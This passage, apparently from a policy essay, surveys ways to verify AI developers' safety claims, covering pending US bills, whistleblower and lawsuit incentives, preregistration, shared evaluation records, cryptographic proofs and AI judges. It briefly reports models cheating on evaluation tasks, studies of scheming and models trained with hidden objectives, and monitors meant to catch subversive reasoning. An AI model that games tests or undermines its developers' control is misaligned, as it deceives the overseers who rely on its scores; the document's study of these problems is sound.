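The code also asks companies to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing.

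### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on advanced AI but had passed none. The main one was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.

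A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model. The developer would pay for routine checks, but the secretary would have the burden of justifying a restriction if the developer asked for a hearing. The developer would also still choose its verifier. Licensing and a yearly government report on verifiers' independence might limit the resulting bias, though auditors in Gujarat were biased despite needing certification.

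Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that only a federal judge could halt a model.

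Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people know a first offer doesn't include everything a company wants, but that this one was still a bad place to start negotiating.

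Other critics worry that regulation will go too far. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have required outside audits, partly because it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless tasks. Representative Scott Franklin supported the FRONTIER Act because it spared startups from "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and has backed California bills on independent assessment and standards for auditors. A large developer may support such rules because it thinks they are needed, because they would burden smaller rivals more, or both.

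*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. The table compares them with Anthropic's leaked draft. The entry on who would have to justify a decision under the FRONTIER Act describes the July version.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a model | Who would have to justify the decision |
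|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Commerce Department | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing approval | The developer, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | The developer, by meeting federal standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay | A federal judge | The government |

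The MONITOR Act most closely resembles drug approval. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

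### Rewards for insiders

Employees may already know that a safety claim is false, so they can sometimes refute it without paying for tests. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. If the employee sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

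This protection costs the state little, but it offers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling shares, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the employee would get $300,000. That might not make up for losing a job at a leading AI company, let alone a fall in the value of the employee's shares.

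Large awards also attract weak claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and gave awards to 47 people. Its staff had to sort through the rest, much as curl's maintainers do with vulnerability reports. Paying only for successful tips limits the government's spending on awards, but it doesn't limit the staff time needed to review tips.

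The federal False Claims Act also lets anyone who knows that a company has cheated the government sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This could apply to a vendor that knowingly used false test results to sell an agency an AI system, but not to one that told the same lie only to private customers.

### Private lawsuits

An outsider who sues a company can get a court order to see its internal records, access that money alone can't buy, but usually has to present a plausible case first. In American securities suits, a judge normally decides whether to dismiss the case before the investors can demand documents, so investors who allege fraud must already have detailed evidence, often from former employees.

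Private plaintiffs also usually have to prove more than the Federal Trade Commission does. In 2003 a California appeals court ruled that a private group suing over health claims had to prove them false, because only government authorities could demand that the advertiser produce its evidence. A competitor that sues over false advertising generally has the same burden. But if the advertisement cites tests, the competitor may win by showing that the tests don't support the claim. The law therefore makes it easier to challenge a company that cites evidence than one that cites none.

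### When a developer sells shares

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. According to *Fortune*, public shareholders would have almost no control over the company, so they could do little about a misleading safety claim except sell their shares or sue.

A company that sells shares to the public has to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Buyers can sue the company over a materially false claim in that statement without showing that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, which gives wealthy institutions a reason to check a developer's claims before the sale. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a risk report, investors have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

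The sums can be much larger than any penalty under SB 53. A 1% fall in the shares of a company worth $500 billion is a loss of $5 billion, or 5,000 times the law's maximum penalty for one violation. The threat would be serious even though only investors who bought at the inflated price could recover their losses.

American courts usually dismiss suits over vague optimism, or *puffery*, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on it. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is probably puffery, but "our filter covers every conversation" is a statement of fact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. An investor might therefore challenge "we believe the risk is very low" if the company's main evidence was a survey whose lowest answer was "<50%". The investor would also have to show that the omission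 mattered to the value of the shares.

Investors and the public don't always care about the same facts. Someone worried about losing control of AI might have wanted to know how close Anthropic was to doubling the speed of its research. Many investors would have considered faster research good news, so the vague phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" might not have cost them anything.

Securities law also encourages vague warnings. Companies list everything that might go wrong, partly because this makes it harder for investors to claim that they weren't warned. A sentence such as "we may be unable to control our models" takes little effort to write and gives readers almost no information about how likely the danger is. But a company can get into legal trouble if it describes a danger as hypothetical when the danger has already occurred.

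### Short-sellers

Short-sellers profit when a company's shares fall, because they borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back for less before returning them. Someone who discovers that a company's safety claim is false can short the company's shares before publishing the evidence, and so keep more of the value of the refutation than most checkers can.

The security company MedSec did something similar in 2016. It found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, in return for a share of the profits from betting against St. Jude. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% the day Muddy Waters published the findings. St. Jude denied the findings and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan doubted part of the evidence, but the FDA later confirmed that some of the devices had security flaws, and in 2017 about 465,000 pacemakers in the United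 States needed a software update. The arrangement paid for a useful check, but it also exposed the flaws to possible attackers before the manufacturer could fix them.

A similar bet on an AI developer would make money only if the shares fell enough to cover the bet's costs. Suppose a team spends $255,000 on labor, roughly what the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's filters would cost, and sells $10 million of borrowed shares. If the shares fall 5%, the team earns $500,000, which leaves $245,000 after labor and before borrowing costs. If they fall 2%, it earns $200,000, which doesn't cover the labor. Investors might also ignore a flaw that endangers the public but doesn't threaten the developer's sales.

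Short-sellers can profit from false claims of danger too, because a frightening report may lower a company's share price before anyone has time to check it. Market-manipulation law forbids knowingly spreading false information to profit from a trade, so a short-seller who warns about AI can face penalties that don't apply to a commentator with no money at stake.

### Warnings and free speech

Several of these duties apply to a company's own claims of danger. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't knowingly exaggerate or understate a model's danger. A company that sells protection against AI attacks also needs evidence for the factual warnings in its advertisements.

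Researchers, journalists and campaigners mostly have no such duty. The US Constitution does not protect false or misleading advertising, but it gives other speech much stronger protection. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, rejecting the idea that false statements are unprotected just because they are false. A developer can sue someone who makes a false factual claim about its product, but it generally has to prove that the claim is false and that the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. A warning about AI in general doesn't identify any company that could sue.

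Some American states have tried to make people who issue warnings about food show evidence. Under a 1995 Texas law, producers can sue someone who knowingly makes a false claim that a perishable food is unsafe, and the court must consider whether the claim rested on reasonable and reliable science. In 1996 a guest on Oprah Winfrey's television show warned that mad cow disease might spread in the United States, and Winfrey said this had stopped her from eating another burger. Texas cattle producers sued. The judge decided the food law didn't apply, and in 1998 a jury found for Winfrey on the remaining claim, but the appeal lasted until 2000. A campaigner without Winfrey's money might have withdrawn even a well-supported warning to avoid four years in court.

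## Ways to make claims cheaper to check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), 59 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits urged developers to go beyond publishing ethical principles and make *verifiable claims*. These are statements that could turn out to be false, and whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. The researchers compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions much more than on what a manufacturer says about safety.

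Companies have since acted on several of the paper's ten recommendations. Red-teaming and bounties are common, outside audits have begun, and since 2022 Nvidia has made AI chips with the kind of security features the paper called for. Universities still lack the computing power to check many of the industry's claims, a problem the paper also raised. The paper acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified at all.

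### Writing a claim that can fail

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. To check this claim, a reader has to find out which evaluations the company used. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

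A developer could answer most of this in the claim itself. The table does so for a made-up coding agent.

| Part of the claim | "Our new agent is safer than its predecessor" |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, with its standard tools and filters |
| Uses | Tasks that paying customers gave it in October 2026 |
| Threshold | It does something its user has forbidden in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks (the predecessor's rate was 1 in 200) |
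| Test | Rerun a random sample of 6,000 tasks; one person reads the record of each run |
| Date | December 1 to 15, 2026; the claim lapses when the developer changes the system |
| Refuting result | 11 or more violations |

If the agent's violation rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would commit six violations on average, and 11 or more only about 4% of the time. A result of zero or one violations would support the claim at 95% confidence. Two to ten would be inconclusive, and the developer should say so before the test. An agent that commits one violation per 10,000 tasks would get zero or one about 88% of the time. An agent no better than its predecessor would almost certainly reach 11.

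The runs would cost about $11,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. Reading the records would take 500 hours at five minutes each, which would cost $75,000 at $150 an hour.

Claims about danger can take the same form. "AI agents delete people's files all the time" becomes checkable if the claimant names a version of the agent and a deletion rate, such as at least 1 in 100 tasks. A tester could then run about 300 tasks for $550, and seeing no deletions would be good grounds to reject the claim.

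The rewritten safety claim covers one kind of harm, and a developer could pick the kind on which its model does best. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include that the developer has considered all the serious threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for real ones, and that the testers got the model's best possible performance.

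The last assumption often depends on the tester's token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. The claim "The model can't complete this attack" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the budget, the software around the model, and their checks for cheating and faulty tasks.

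Apollo Research has drafted claims about a harder subject, whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, which match the four questions in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. Under the design Apollo published in September 2026, embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify such claims. At $300,000 per expert per year, the pilot's labor costs $600,000, or $150,000 per claim.

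If a developer claims its model never attempted subversion during internal use, a single transcript of an attempt would refute it. If the developer claims it would detect subversive reasoning, evaluators could plant examples and count how many its monitors catch. The claim that strong evaluations and red-teaming "suggest" no tendency toward subversion is harder to check because almost any result is compatible with "suggest" until someone adds a threshold.

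### One run, several checkers

A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay for the same test of the same model. The EvalEval Coalition argues on Hugging Face that this happens because people usually publish only a score, without the answers behind it. If all four ran PaperBench, they would together spend about $38,000. If the first published a complete record, the others could regrade the recorded answers for $1,320 each, and the total would be about $13,500.

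*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format the coalition has created for such records. Each record identifies who ran the test, whether they worked for the developer, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and how they calculated the score. It can also include every question and answer. Software converts results from three popular testing programs into this format. Nobody can change a record after the project accepts it, so corrections appear alongside the original.

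By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the collection would save that much only if someone would otherwise have repeated every run. The coalition also hopes that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That is plausible for tests in which agents train models, because those are very hard to shorten. For other agent tests, halving the number of tasks would save just as much as using each result twice.

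Most existing records lack details that a checker needs. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of results didn't identify the service or software that ran the model. According to a guide for policymakers from Evaluation Cards, a website that displays such records, only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of the setup. These gaps matter because the setup can greatly change the score. LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam with one testing program and 48.8 with another.

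Complete records can reveal why two checkers disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared each answer with the one in the official records. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official record for a Pythia model contained blank answers, which scored zero, but the model gave real answers in the rerun. Someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the model or suspected the first tester of dishonesty.

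A checker who reuses a record inherits its mistakes, and a record supplied by the developer is still the developer's own account. Developers may also train later models on shared test questions, deliberately or by accident, so Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some test sets private. These bodies could still publish the answers to questions they have retired.

### Registering tests in advance

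A tester who tries many settings and reports only the best result can mislead people without falsifying anything. If a tester tries 11 settings, each with an independent 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, there is a 43% chance that at least one will show it. Registering the test publicly beforehand prevents this selective reporting, or at least lets readers see it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered tests of models that didn't exist yet. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they publicly fixed their data, the configurations, the rules for excluding results, the thresholds, and the kinds of future models that would count. They then ran the test on the six eligible models that came out afterwards, so they couldn't have chosen a model because it gave the answer they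 wanted.

A safety checker could do the same for a developer's next release. Kaur would register the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test can detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before the developer decides whether to deploy the model. A checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that testers should check their questions and scoring code first and write down the result they expect.

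Registration costs little money, but *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers in other fields found it stressful and said it made projects longer, though they still recommended it. AI publication venues didn't require it at the time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences at least make researchers disclose whether they registered a study, and have reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

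Registering a threshold doesn't guarantee that a developer will respect it. When Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded Anthropic's limit on one research test, the company turned to other evidence. But the limit was already on record, so METR and everyone else could see what had happened.

Public registration also lets the developer prepare for the planned test. To prevent this, a checker can publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, as Anthropic did with unpatched vulnerabilities, and reveal the plan after the test.

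### Proving that a score is genuine

Hashes can also help a developer prove a score without giving anyone its model. The method relies on a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated it on several kinds of machine-learning model in 2024. A safety test could work like this:

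1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Changing any of them would change the hash, so the developer can't secretly substitute another model.
2. The checker then supplies the questions, too late for the developer to train that model on them.
3. The developer runs the model and expresses its calculations as a very large set of equations. From these it produces a short proof that the answers came from the model with that hash, and that the score follows from the answers.
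4. The checker's computer verifies the proof, typically in seconds, and never sees the weights.

The developer pays nearly all of the cost. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass of a text through a model with 13 billion weights, when the pass itself normally takes less than a second. At that rate, proving a test with 1,000 short answers would take up to 250 hours on a graphics processor, or $625 at $2.50 an hour.

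The leading models are much larger. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per answer. Proving the 1,000 answers would then cost about $48,000, and proving the 30,000 needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $1.4 million. Proofs for an agent that takes hundreds of steps would cost far more. The methods are improving, though. ZKTorch, from 2025, produced proofs up to six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose system.

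Secure hardware takes much less computing time. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes hashes of the program, the model and the test as it loads them, runs the test, and signs the hashes and the score with a secret key from the manufacturer. The checker then verifies the signature. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 this way, keeping the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. In an earlier study, Nvidia's secure chips slowed typical uses of a language model by less than 7%.

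The checker has to trust the chip instead of a mathematical proof. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which most criminals lack but a developer testing its own model in its own data center has. The test should therefore run on a computer that someone else controls.

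Both methods establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. They don't show that customers get the same model, unless the developer also provides a proof or signature with the answers it sends them. They also don't show that the test was any good. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first calculation for GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. A cryptographic proof of that figure would have been valid, but people then reviewed the runs and found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

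Even an honest score may not support the conclusion people draw from it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. The second question is much easier, so a high score on a multiple-choice test may overstate what someone knows. Similarly, a model that can spot errors planted in a laboratory protocol may not be able to help a person whose experiment has failed.

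### Letting AI do the checking

For the made-up coding agent, reading the records cost almost seven times as much as running the tasks. If each record is 20,000 tokens long, an AI judge that costs $15 per million tokens could read all 6,000 for $1,800 instead of $75,000.

Several free tools automate this kind of work. ASSERT writes test cases, runs them on a system and scores the results. It gives a reason for each verdict, the rule it applied, and the message or action that justified it, so a person can check the verdict without reading the whole record. Anthropic released two similar tools, Petri and Bloom, in 2025. For Bloom, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of 11 AI judges with their own. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' scores, and the next best had 0.75. This is good agreement about which transcripts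 were worse, but 40 transcripts are too few to show how often a judge misses a rare violation.

Finding an unknown problem is harder than scoring a transcript. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. An AI investigator later found the objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate was 42% when another AI combined the findings of many investigations. Newer models would probably do better.

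Checkers already depend on AI when there is too much for people to read. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organization, spent six days at OpenAI in summer 2026 investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the scale of the incident forced them to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

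Adding a second AI judge helps less if both overlook the same things. If each judge misses 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 4%. But if the second misses 60% of the violations that the first missed, together they miss 12%. Models tend to make the same mistakes. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A judge may be especially likely to accept the mistakes of a model that resembles it.

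People can reread some of the records that the AI cleared, but this is expensive when violations are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cleared records contain a violation, someone would have to read about 3,000 of them and find none. That would cost $37,500, half the price of having people read everything. A cheaper way to measure how many violations the AI catches is to plant known ones among the records, as long as they resemble real ones.

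In the inspection game, cutting the cost of a check from $50,000 to $5,000 would reduce bluffing from 20% to 2%. If vendors publish 1,000 claims a month and checkers need to examine 10% of them, the same cut would lower the monthly cost of checking from $5 million to $500,000. But AI also makes claims cheaper to produce. If vendors publish ten times as many claims as a result, checking will again cost $5 million a month.

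Whether AI helps checkers more than claimants therefore depends on the claim. It helps checkers a lot when anyone can use the product or read the records. It helps much less when the claim is about private logs, because checkers still need permission to see them, while anyone can write the claim without permission. Checkers can also ask claimants to do more of the work. For example, if a vulnerability report includes a script that crashes the program, a computer can test it in minutes, but an expert may need hours to check a long and plausible description.

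### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have gone further than anyone else in making claims easier to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a formal language so a computer could check each step. This took until 2014, but anyone can now repeat the check by running a program.

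AI systems can also write formal proofs, which a small program checks step by step. If that program works correctly, it won't accept a bad proof, even from an AI that is dishonest or has blind spots. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem is supposed to mean, but this is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

Nobody can formally state most claims about AI safety. "No user can obtain instructions for a nerve agent" would need a mathematical definition of which texts count as instructions. Researchers have had more success where a system's inputs and outputs are a few measurable quantities. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental neural networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took inputs such as the distance and speed of the other plane, so the researchers could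 state exactly what the network should do when that plane was far away and much slower.

Engineers can also prove things about the ordinary software around a model. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about $6 million at $300,000 per person-year. A developer could use the same method to prove that a program never sends a user a message that hasn't gone through the filter. The proof would cover only that program, not conversations that took another route, as contractors' chats might have during the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. The developer would still have to test whether the filter recognizes a dangerous message.
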